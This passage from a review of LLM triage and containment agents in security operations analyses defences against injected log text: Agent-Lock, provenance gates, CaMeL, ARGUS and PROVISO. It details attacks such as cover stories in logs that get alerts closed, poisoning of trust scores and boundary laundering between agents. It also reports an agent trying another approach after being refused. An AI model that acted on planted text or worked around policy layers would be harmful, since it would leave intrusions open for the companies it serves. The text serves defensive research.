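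He also tried the adaptive attacker on the complete pipeline. Only eight of the 25 exposed attacks had a field that the intruder could write, and the attacker was allowed four rounds against each. To succeed, it had to get every alert about the attack closed. It tried seven and failed on all of them. Gemini 4 closed the alert for the eighth before the attacker had added anything, although it had kept that alert open in the earlier run. The model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an alert it keeps open in one run might be closed in another.

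### Protection from redundant alerts

In the three worlds where Gemini 4 lost no attacks, it wrongly closed 109 of the 395 alerts it read that contained attack events. No attack was lost because an analyst still received another alert about each one. In two of the seven adaptive attacks, the cover story got its target alert closed, but another alert remained that the intruder could not write to.

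The graph produces many of these extra alerts. When a signal raises the risk of one person, device or service, 40% of its weight also goes to the neighbours. In the health-check case, signals from the server could also raise the risk of the account that runs the website and of other machines the intruder reaches from there. The intruder's words appear on the server's command line, but they may not appear anywhere in the events behind the other alerts. The program does not pass risk through anything with more than 150 neighbours, to prevent shared systems from spreading it everywhere.

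Better detection mattered more than the policy's limits. On one world, Gemini 4 brought 37% of all attacks to analysts when it ran after the basic detectors and 67% when it ran at the end of the complete pipeline, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. The policy doesn't let the model close high-risk alerts, so skipping the model for those alerts cuts calls by 19% without changing any outcome.

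This redundancy creates work. The pipeline opened 4.3 dossiers for each attack it detected, compared with 2.2 without the graph. Each dossier holds one day's alerts about one person, device or service. Canale suggests merging related alerts into one incident but did not build this. If a SOC merged them before triage and let the model close the whole incident, one wrong answer could dismiss every alert about an attack. It would be safer to have the model judge the alerts separately, then merge the remaining ones for the analyst.

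The simulator also makes this kind of protection easier, because it logs every layer of the company and keeps complete records of who owns which device. A company with gaps in its logs would have fewer independent alerts about the same intrusion, and perhaps only the one that contains the cover story.

### When stated confidence never changes

The policy's confidence limit works only if the model states lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for companies that cannot send their logs to an outside provider. Every training example gave the confidence as 0.9, so the trained model stated 0.9 every time. Because 0.9 is the policy's limit, every "benign" answer passed. On one of the worlds, the limit stopped 26 closures by flash-lite and 16 by Gemini 4, but none by the trained models.

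The table shows how each model performed in the complete pipeline on the first three worlds.

| Model | Lost of 25 exposed attacks | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass through the examples | 15 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, two passes | 0 | 10.2 |

The version trained for two passes also always output a confidence of 0.9. It lost nothing because it closed few alerts, so a SOC could not treat its zero losses as evidence that the confidence limit was working. The written summaries from the first two Qwen versions did not help either, because they repeated a stock sentence from the training examples.

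In the table, the one-pass model and the version with reinforcement learning had both trained on all the attack types in the test. On those types, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones, seems to help. Canale also trained models without ten of the types. After one pass through the examples, such a model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about attack types it had never seen. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 43% and 86% in six runs, while a second pass lowered it to 13%.

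The rewards may explain the increase. Closing a false positive earned 1 point and sending it to review earned 0. Closing an attack lost 1 point and sending it to review earned 0.5. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing it earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model trained this way should learn to close an alert it considers 35% likely to be an attack, which few SOCs would want. Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%, but wrongful closures fell clearly in only one of two runs, partly because the training method rescales rewards within each group of answers, which often cancels the larger penalty. He therefore treats the reward explanation as a hypothesis.

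Even when a model's stated confidence varies, it may be a poor guide to whether its verdicts are correct. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where zero is perfect. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as always stating 0.5, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. A convincing cover story can also raise the model's confidence along with its chance of being wrong. Canale proposes, but has not tested, calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict instead of from its text, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training.

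### Attacks that never reach triage

Limits on closing alerts cannot help catch an attack that raises no alert. Canale set the exceptions in the detection rules using 16 of the 26 attack types. On the first three worlds, the complete pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten (17%). Its overall detection rate of 61% therefore depends heavily on what share of the attacks belong to the 16 types.

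Detection was even harder in real logs. Canale ran several of the detection methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a known red-team exercise. Even with 100 false positives allowed a day, the methods found red-team activity only once, through a single alert. The records come from one source and have no tables linking people to devices, so the graph had little to connect. The simulated worlds contain about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would face, and a real SOC's queue would be mostly false positives.

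### The cost of faster containment

Canale also simulated what would happen if the model's verdicts triggered containment. In one version, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the program isolated the machine or account as soon as the model answered "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if it answered "benign", and sent everything else to a person.

With human review, the company contained 32 of the 73 attacks, taking a median of 28.7 minutes and requiring 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes and required six reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks. Many attacks got no response because their alerts had already been closed. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, and the human-review median depends on the review delays that Canale assumed.

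Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an emergency. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14, lowering the error rate only from 12.5% to about 9%. Canale would allow automatic containment only in the few cases where the model is confident and a mistake would do little damage, which requires separate limits on what the agent may isolate.

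## Rules outside the model that block harmful actions

Canale's policy layer limits which alerts a model may close. A policy layer can also limit containment. The model proposes an action, such as isolating a server, and the layer carries it out only if its rules allow it. An intruder's text may change the proposal but not the rules. The guidance in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* states that "The model is never the control" and recommends refusing every tool call that no rule permits and sending high-impact actions to a person.

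Addington works this idea out for a SOC in a design called Agent-Lock, which treats the agent as an operator that nobody should trust.

### How Agent-Lock reaches a verdict

Before the model reads a log entry, Agent-Lock removes or escapes text that resembles an instruction. It also tags the remaining text with its provenance, a record of the source and field it came from. Like any filter, this cleaning can fail, so the rest of the system is designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes take control of the agent.

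The model must then write its proposal as a typed action, a record with fixed fields for the kind of action, the target, a justification, a risk level and a plan for undoing the action. The record also lists preconditions, the facts that would justify the action, with the source, the log entry and the model's confidence for each. In Addington's example, the agent proposes to isolate a machine because the EDR tool has verified that the machine is contacting an attacker's server. A program can look up the log entry for that precondition, which would be much harder if the model had written its proposal in prose.

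Next, a policy engine checks the action against the company's records. The asset register ranks machines by importance, from Tier-0, which includes the servers that handle everyone's logins, down to Tier-3. Identity records show which accounts belong to administrators, executives or automated services. Change-control records show what work people have approved and when. For example, the engine could use these records to stop an agent from killing a process that is keeping a server busy if that process is a backup running in a planned maintenance window. For high-impact actions, the engine also requires evidence from sources whose trust score is above a threshold.

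Finally, the engine evaluates the action together with other recent ones. It then allows the action, blocks it and sends the model an error message, or escalates it by paging an analyst. Agent-Lock logs every verdict with the version of the rules then in force. After an outage, the company can therefore check whether a rule was wrong, which is easier than working out why a model made a mistake.

### The Tier-0 rule and its proof

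The central rule blocks any action on a list of disruptive actions if its target is a Tier-0 asset. Addington proves that, under this rule, an attacker who alters a log record cannot get the agent to disrupt a Tier-0 asset.

An action runs only if the engine allows it. The engine blocks every listed action against a Tier-0 target, and it bases this decision only on the action and the register. False log text may lead the model to propose isolating a login server, but it doesn't change the register, so the engine still blocks the action. Addington assumes that the attacker alters at most one log record per decision, but the proof holds for any number of altered records because none of them changes the register.

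The rule depends on the register being correct. If someone has entered a login server as Tier-2, the rule does not protect it. Agent-Lock treats machines missing from the register as Tier-0, so the rule still protects those. Agent-Lock copies the register once an hour and caches each label for up to another hour, so a correction might take up to two hours to take effect.

The rule applies only to actions, so it doesn't help if the agent believes the health-check story and does nothing. In that case, the SOC has to rely on limits on closing alerts.

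### Blocking the gateway's address

In the variant of the invented case, forged log entries make the company's network gateway look like the source of the suspicious traffic. If the agent proposes isolating the gateway and the register lists it as Tier-0, the rule blocks the action. But the agent could propose blocking the gateway's address, which would have much the same effect.

Addington's formal list of disruptive actions consists of isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing an access list. The sample code in his appendix covers only isolation and shutdown. Neither includes blocking an address, so the Tier-0 rule as printed would not stop an agent from blocking the Microsoft update server or the company's own DNS server, both of which are his examples. He introduces the formal list as examples and may have intended a longer one, but the proof covers only the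 listed actions.

Two other rules might protect the gateway. The sample rule for blocking an address requires evidence from a trusted source, but it checks only the first precondition and takes the source's name from the model's proposal, so a misled model could pass by citing a trusted source first. The forged entries also come from one of the company's servers, whose logs the engine may well treat as trusted. A reachability rule blocks actions that would cut the SOC off from its log collectors, its EDR tools or the login service. That would help if the SOC reaches these through the gateway, but if they are all on the internal network, an action could cut the company's internet connection without breaking the rule.

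If address blocks were added to the list, the agent could no longer block any outside address, because an attacker's outside address is not in the asset register and the engine treats anything missing from the register as Tier-0. The rule would need a different default for outside addresses and a separate list of those the company depends on.

A refusal might even lead the agent to try a harmful action that the rules don't cover. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners give agents permission, one person described refusing several requests and watching the agent try another approach. An agent that gets an error message when it tries to isolate the gateway might try blocking the address next.

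Addington accepts that a missing rule leaves a gap. He recommends that people review every rule change and replay archived cases before release, but a replay can't reveal a harmful action that none of those cases contains.

A short list of permitted actions has a similar weakness. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model chooses from six kinds of action, including blocking an address, killing a process and disabling a user. A program then writes the command from a template and checks that the target has the right format. This stops the model from inventing commands, but a request to block the gateway's address would still pass the format check.

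The live test used 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the address behind a password-guessing attack 36 times, including after an alert that contained an injection. One action was to kill a process, but its target was invalid, so the format check would have rejected it. The other four were to block an address when the expected response was to disable a misused account, though blocking an address was a valid choice from the list. All 41 actions waited for human approval and none ran, so the test did not measure their effects.

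### Budgets and limits on sequences

An agent can also do damage through several actions that each look acceptable. Agent-Lock therefore limits the number of disruptive actions allowed for each machine and account in a set period. It also escalates when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds.

Addington illustrates the danger with an agent that kills a monitoring process and then makes a malicious change to an access list. The count would not stop this agent, because it takes only two actions. An agent that acted once every 20 seconds could also take 180 medium-risk actions an hour without triggering the count. The budgets would have to catch such cases, but Addington gives no figures for them. If a budget is tight, an intruder might exhaust it by provoking false containment actions, leaving the agent unable to respond to the real attack without waiting for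 a person.

Addington has not tested these limits, but evidence from office tasks suggests that a check needs to remember earlier steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user had forbidden. For example, an agent may email a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data that the user said not to send. Their monitor detected 69 of 80 such violations, but only 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps.

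A program then blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess. Out of 120 malicious runs, the number with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. However, when the monitor had only partial records, blocking whatever it could not assess cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. A SOC with gaps in its logs could have a similar problem.

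### Learning which sources to trust

Agent-Lock keeps a trust score *τ*, between 0 and 1, for each combination of source and field. After an action runs, it updates the score of the evidence behind it:

*τ*(new) = (1 − *η*) × *τ*(old) + *η* × *y*

Here *y* is 1 if the outcome was good (the evidence proved right and the action was safe) and 0 if it was bad. The rate *η* sets how quickly the score changes.

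Addington gives no values, but suppose *η* is 0.1, the threshold for high-impact actions is 0.8, and a source starts at 0.5. One good outcome raises the score to 0.55, and nine raise it to 0.81, just enough to support a high-impact action. One bad outcome then lowers it to 0.73.

An attacker could exploit this by behaving well at first. An intruder who controls a server could attack it from throwaway addresses and let the server report those attacks accurately. The agent would rightly block the addresses, and the trust score for the server's logs would rise to 0.94 after 20 good outcomes. A forged entry naming the gateway as the attacker would then pass the trust check. If someone recognised the resulting action as a mistake, the score would fall only to 0.85, so a second forged entry would pass too. The score would drop below the threshold, to 0.76, only after someone had recognised the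 second action as a mistake as well.

Addington proves that the updates can't weaken the Tier-0 rule, which ignores trust scores, and that bad outcomes only reduce the set of other actions the engine allows. Good outcomes enlarge that set, which he does not discuss. An attacker might also provoke false alarms through an honest source until the engine stops accepting that source's evidence. The published procedure updates trust only after an action has run, so the source's trust score might be hard to restore.

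A fixed rule avoids this kind of manipulation. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the agent cannot issue a verdict until it has corroborating evidence from at least two distinct sources, no matter how reliable one of them has been. In the gateway case, this would help only if the second source was outside the captured server.

### The test on 50 synthetic cases

Addington built 50 cases by embedding network traffic from the public Bot-IoT dataset in invented SOC records. Twenty cases contained clear threats, 15 unusual but harmless behaviour, ten prompt injections, and five spoofed logs that implicated the company's own machines. He ran each case five times with GPT-4 alone, with a check on the action's format, and with Agent-Lock.

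| Result | GPT-4 alone | Format check | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action executed, clear threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations, harmless behaviour | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations, injections and spoofed logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Addington defines the violation rate as the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out a destructive or incorrect action. Each violation row covers 15 cases, or 75 runs, but none of the four non-zero rates matches a whole number of runs, even if the percentages were rounded. For example, 14% of 75 is 10.5 and 22% is 16.5.

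All four percentages would fit if he had divided by the full set of 50 cases, giving 7, 5, 11 and 9 violations. GPT-4 alone would then have caused harm in 7 of the 15 harmless cases (47%) and 11 of the 15 adversarial ones (73%). Another of his results supports this reading. When he switched off only Agent-Lock's trust check, eight of the ten injections succeeded. That is far above the table's 22% for GPT-4 with no safeguards, and removing one check should not make Agent-Lock worse than having no safeguards. The paper does not confirm this explanation, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

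The zero rates hold whichever denominator is used, but zero violations in 15 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%. The ten injections were also an easy test of the trust check, because they arrived in the browser identifier, which the engine already treated as untrusted. An intruder who could write to a more trusted source might succeed more often.

Addington tested only the checks on individual actions, and he does not report how often Agent-Lock escalated cases to a person. Since Agent-Lock executed the correct action in 94% of runs with clear threats, it can't have escalated many of those. It could have avoided violations in the other 30 cases by escalating all of them, which would be safe but would give analysts more work.

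The checks added little delay, averaging 54 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds for GPT-4 to answer. Koutidis and colleagues, who also use further model calls to screen the model's input and output, saw the median time per call rise from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

### What the person approving an action needs to see

Escalation helps only if the analyst can judge the action better than the engine can. Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's judgment depends on the approval prompt. They split 80 volunteers into four groups, gave each group a different prompt, and asked each volunteer to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them harmful.

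| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The reviewers were volunteers recruited through social media, and half the requests they saw were harmful. An analyst may pay less attention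 when only one request in a thousand is harmful.

For the gateway, a prompt to approve the block would be nearly useless if it showed only the address. A better prompt would also show that the address belongs to the gateway, that blocking it would take the company offline, and that all the evidence comes from a server already under suspicion. The program should take these facts from company records, not from the agent, since a misled agent would probably describe the action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues follow this principle in their monitor, which never uses the agent's account of what it did.

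### Actions that a SOC can undo

The approval prompt should also show whether the action is reversible, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses reversibility and the damage a mistake would do to decide which actions need approval. A program first denies dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

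SOC staff disagree about how far being able to undo an action justifies automating it. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. One analyst argued that acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automated responses too risky.

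Both may be right about different actions. Koutidis and colleagues allow their model to quarantine a file or delete it, and only quarantine is easy to reverse. Restarting a backup process does not restore data lost when the agent killed it. An administrator can unblock the gateway by removing a firewall rule, but the command to remove it may have to travel through that gateway. Agent-Lock requires a rollback plan for every action, but the model writes the plan and neither of the sample rules checks it. A SOC would need to test the reverse command in advance and keep a separate route for sending it.

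### Approval fatigue and over-reliance

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by turning on a mode that skips every prompt. Agent-Lock tries to prevent approval fatigue by letting low-risk actions run without approval if they stay within budget and rest on trusted evidence. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), adjusting approval to the risk is the only approach expected to provide both little fatigue and high security, but no product had adopted it by May 2026.

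Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed what analysts at a university SOC did with an agent's advice. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built the agent, which gathered evidence, drafted a report and recommended what to do. The agent could read data but not change anything.

Across 108 tickets, the other analysts deleted the recommended action in 34 and never added an action that the agent had not proposed. In the seven tickets where the verdicts directly conflicted, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The analysts' corrections therefore mostly prevented unnecessary action, which is what the gateway needs. There is less reason to expect such a review to catch an attack that the agent had dismissed, because an analyst who reads that no action is necessary may agree. But the researchers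 did not independently check the verdicts, so there may have been no missing actions to add.

The analysts also deleted the agent's stated uncertainty in 26 tickets. Sometimes they had good reason to be more certain than the agent. Many of its uncertain verdicts concerned a tunnelling service, and the analysts knew that students on the network often use it, while the agent did not. Even so, anyone who reads those tickets later won't see that the agent was uncertain.

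Being able to check the evidence themselves made analysts much more willing to use the agent. They used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary code attach screenshots from the original tools, and analysts used the agent on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The screenshots showed that the model had not invented a result, but they would not expose an intruder's cover story, because a screenshot of the command line would reproduce the intruder's words.

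Banstola and colleagues found some evidence that analysts do not trust the agent blindly, since they changed its verdicts and caught an indicator it had made up. But these were experienced analysts using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and the researchers accept that official approval might make people less careful. By the end, one analyst said they no longer worked tickets without it. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also worry about over-reliance. As they delegate more to models, they become less concerned about false alarms and more concerned about the attacks they will miss.

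In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose sending people fewer low-value decisions when they are busy, while regularly requiring them to review some decisions the system would otherwise handle alone. The system would also record everything it handled without them, so that someone could later find an attack it had dismissed. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet measured whether this keeps reviewers alert.

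## Tying each action to trusted data

In Addington's sample rule for blocking an address, the model names the source of its own evidence. In a provenance check, ordinary code instead records the source and field of every value as it reads the logs. When the agent proposes an action, the code traces the target back to that record. It refuses the action if the target comes from text that an attacker could have written, even if the model's reasons sound good.

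### Tracing the gateway's address

In the gateway case, suppose the agent has read the captured server's forged log entries and proposes to block the gateway's address. A parser, the program that splits each log entry into named fields, has already tagged every address with the log and field it came from. The check reads the tag on the proposed address and consults a list of who can write to that field, so the result depends on where the agent found the address.

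| Where the gateway's address came from | Who could have set it | What the check returns |
|---|---|---|
| Free text in a log message, or the model's own summary | The intruder | Refuse: no address field supplies it |
| The source-address field of an entry in the captured server's log | The intruder, who controls that log | Allow if any parsed address will do; refuse if the check distrusts the server |
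| The destination field of the firewall's own record | The firewall wrote the record, but the intruder chose the destination | Allow, unless another rule protects the gateway |

A parser processes a forged entry in the right format like any other, putting the gateway's address in the source-address field. Pandey and Bhujang's list of attacker-written fields would not help here because it covers only what a remote stranger can write. Instead, once a machine is under suspicion, the check has to downgrade everything that machine reports, including its true reports about the real attacker.

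The firewall's record is harder to deal with because the intruder can influence it without altering it. They can make the captured server contact the gateway every minute, and the firewall will record those connections accurately. The gateway's address then comes from a trusted field in a trusted log, even though the intruder chose it. An asset-based rule, such as Agent-Lock's protection for critical machines, could still prevent the block if it covered addresses.

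*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a study of agents that run continuously, explains why this check belongs outside the model. It compares a gate in ordinary code with a weaker design that shows the model the provenance tags and asks it to refuse. The weaker design leaves the decision to the model, which the attacker is trying to mislead. The gate refuses an action by default when provenance is missing or when it does not recognise the kind of action, and it gives a named reason for each refusal. In the gateway case, a useful reason would be that the address appears only in logs from a machine under investigation.

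### Nguyen's test on a deployed system

Nguyen (2026) tried this kind of check on a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model reads logs and can change firewall rules with no person in between. In the attack, which Nguyen calls "actuator hijacking", text in a log causes the system to carry out a harmful privileged action. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only generate activity on a machine the SOC monitors.

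The study's abstract lists five categories of attack. Detection suppression hides an intrusion, and adversarial enforcement turns the response against the company's own network. The other three, judging by their names, involve an action that reaches more machines than it should (blast-radius leverage), a falsified incident record (incident-integrity manipulation) and text from one case affecting another (context bleed).

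Nguyen's defence requires every argument of every privileged action to come from a trusted, tagged field, never from the model's free-text reasoning. Attackers hijacked the undefended system in three of eight test scenarios, which covered four of the categories. In one of the three, the system blocked the network gateway. With the full defence, no hijack got past enforcement.

This is useful evidence that the gateway attack can work on a real system, which Addington's synthetic cases could not show. The evidence for the defence is much weaker. Zero hijacks in eight scenarios is compatible with a true rate as high as about 31%, and Nguyen acknowledges that the study covers one model and one deployment. The abstract does not list the trusted fields or separate the effect of the provenance rule from the rest of the "full defence". The forged entry in the captured server's log would be the revealing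 test, because a rule that trusts parsed fields would accept the entry if that log counted as a trusted source.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Nguyen's rule belongs to a family of designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that selects actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and selects which tools to call. Another model, the reader, processes untrusted text but has no privileged tools. An instruction in that text can corrupt the reader's answer but cannot make the reader call a privileged tool.

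CaMeL, a design from 2025, makes the separation stricter. The planner writes a short Python program before it sees any data. Suppose an analyst asks the agent to block the outside address that the web server keeps contacting. The program would fetch the firewall's records for that server, find the address it contacts every minute, check that the address is outside the company, and block it. An interpreter then runs the program and passes the log contents from step to step as variables that the planner never reads. If a step needs language skills, such as summarising a command line, the interpreter sends the text to the reader.

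The interpreter also records what each value depends on. Before each tool call, it can check the arguments against a policy, such as one requiring that an address to block come from the firewall's destination field. In CaMeL, the fixed program stops injected text from adding steps, and the policies stop it from putting a harmful value into a legitimate step.

Injected text can still determine which of a fixed program's existing steps run, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. For example, if a triage program closes an alert when the reader finds the command line legitimate, the injected words "approved health check" can get the alert closed. The intruder then keeps the connection even though the program ran as written.

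### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which one agent delegates work to several others, with each agent running CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. They switched off all policies on arguments, so this result reflects only the protection from the fixed program.

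CaMeL helped older models most. It cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the rate was already only 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result doesn't mean the model is immune, since adaptive attackers in other research have beaten every frontier model they tried.

CaMeL reduced task completion more on a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing it, so someone has to document the structure of every output in advance. A SIEM that already sorts its logs into named fields makes this easier, but an unfamiliar log format encountered during an incident would not come with documentation.

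In October 2026, researchers developing a rival defence called APEX reran CaMeL with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *APEX* (2026) reports that CaMeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.0% to 1.1%. Without attacks, it completed 76.3% of tasks, compared with 88.7% for the undefended agent. On a benchmark that puts the attacker's tools alongside the legitimate ones, 13.8% of attacks succeeded. An adaptive attacker raised the rate from 10.75% to 26.25% on a subset of those cases. CaMeL's designers might have configured it differently, especially its policies.

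CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a task may require writing a program, correcting it after errors and calling the reader several times. This delay is a drawback for containment, where minutes matter.

### Laundering text between agents

A SOC may use one agent for triage and another for containment. This creates a gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, but the first two planners never received its text because it was passed as a variable. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner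 treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well as the colleague.

In a SOC, a triage agent could likewise pass on a summary containing an intruder's command line, and the containment agent would read it as an order. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this gap if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

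Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it passes provenance tags along with the data. Boundary laundering had caused every successful attack on the agents that ran CaMeL individually. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, which lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, a difference small enough to be noise. Any SOC that splits work between agents would need something similar, because provenance tags can't protect later agents if they are lost when one agent writes to another.

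### Requests that leave the action open

All of this works best when the user says what to do, as in "Block the outside address that the web server keeps contacting". But by the time an analyst can write that request, most of the investigation is over. An agent that responds to alerts usually gets something closer to "investigate this and deal with it" and has to work out the right action from the logs.

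In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when a request left the action itself open than when it specified the action, whether it also specified the details or left them to the content. Defences that restrict an agent's actions worked better than filters against their adaptive attacker, but such defences need a clear statement of the intended actions to enforce. The attacker could also reuse its own successes. PIGuard, a filter that stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the adapted ones.

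A planner that has not seen the evidence can write a cautious program with a branch for each likely finding, but an intruder can then influence which branch runs. If the program may contain only actions that the analyst named, the agent loses the ability to respond to anything unexpected, which was the reason for replacing playbooks with agents.

### ARGUS: allowing evidence to justify an action

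*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) presents a defence for tasks of this kind. Its typical example is a request to pay the latest electricity bill, where the amount and the account appear only in the bill. The agent cannot act if it treats the bill purely as data, but if it obeys everything in the bill, an attacker can add a second payment.

ARGUS keeps a graph of what the agent has read and done, with links showing which material led to which action. It then works in four steps:

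1. When new text arrives, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A claim that nothing earlier supports is anomalous.
2. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, a model traces each argument back to the passages that support it.
3. If any argument rests on an anomalous passage, a model decides whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value.
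4. A model checks that the action stays within limits drawn from the user's original request.

If the action fails the audit, ARGUS blocks it and lists what the agent should verify before trying again. In the health-check case, ARGUS would treat the claim in the command line as anomalous unless the agent had already found the health check in the company's own schedule. In a similar example from Weng and colleagues, ARGUS rejects the phrase "per compliance policy" in a document because the agent never looked up such a policy. However, ARGUS only audits actions that change something. A SOC would have to classify closing an alert as such an action, or the agent could dismiss the intrusion without an audit.

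Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 40 tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and attacked each in eight ways. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the share of unattacked tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, or two tasks out of 40. It used 1.24 times as many tokens. Marking outside text with delimiters, a simple method related to field labelling, gave an attack success rate of 34.7%, slightly above the 28.8% with no defence. A defence that limits the agent to tools the request seems to need cut the rate to 8.8%, but the agent then completed only 65.0% of unattacked tasks.

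Labelling passages made the largest difference. When the researchers removed that step and treated each document as benign, 25.0% of attacks succeeded. When they instead gave the attackers the complete design and a record of why each attempt had failed, the overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but the rate for attacks hidden in messages between agents rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Such messages naturally contain claims about what someone has already approved.

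All four steps depend on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, reading the attacker's text, so ARGUS makes deception harder but can't offer the guarantee that a fixed rule would. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task 34.1% of the time with ARGUS, compared with 38.4% with no defence. Stopping the attacker's action therefore did not usually get the legitimate work done. That may be enough for an intruder, since a containment agent that keeps getting blocked leaves the connection open.

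### PROVISO: learning which part needs authority

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the rule that a trusted source, such as the user or the company's policy, must authorize an action's operation and target, while the other arguments may come from outside material. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, the amount can come from the invoice, but a line in the invoice cannot change the recipient to account C.

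In alert response, this rule catches the most dangerous argument, but it also prevents most useful containment because the analyst usually does not know the target in advance. A SOC's policy could instead authorise a class of targets beforehand, such as any outside address that the company does not depend on. The particular address could then come from the logs.

PROVISO trains a small neural network on past outcomes to score the agent's proposal against an alternative, rather than enforcing the rule directly. The alternative may be a refusal or a different action, and PROVISO carries out whichever of the two scores higher. Each passage given to the network has a tag marking it as trusted material, outside material or part of a proposed action. Comparing alternatives makes sense for a SOC, where refusing to isolate a machine can also cause harm.

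On AgentDojo, PROVISO held attack success to 0.28%, and the agent completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, more than with any of the six defences it was compared with. But outside text reached the network as part of the proposed courses of action, without its own tag, so the result is little evidence of how much tracking provenance helped. A separate payment test kept the two apart and made them conflict in a quarter of cases, and unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4%.

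PROVISO needs labelled outcomes from each setting and has not been tested against attacks adapted to it. On AgentDojo, it also ran both courses of action in a restorable copy of the environment before choosing. Few companies have a copy of their network where they could test isolating the gateway. A SOC could instead use the version that chooses between the proposal and a refusal, but it would still need many examples of good and bad containment, including rare attacks.

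### APEX: fixing the permissions first

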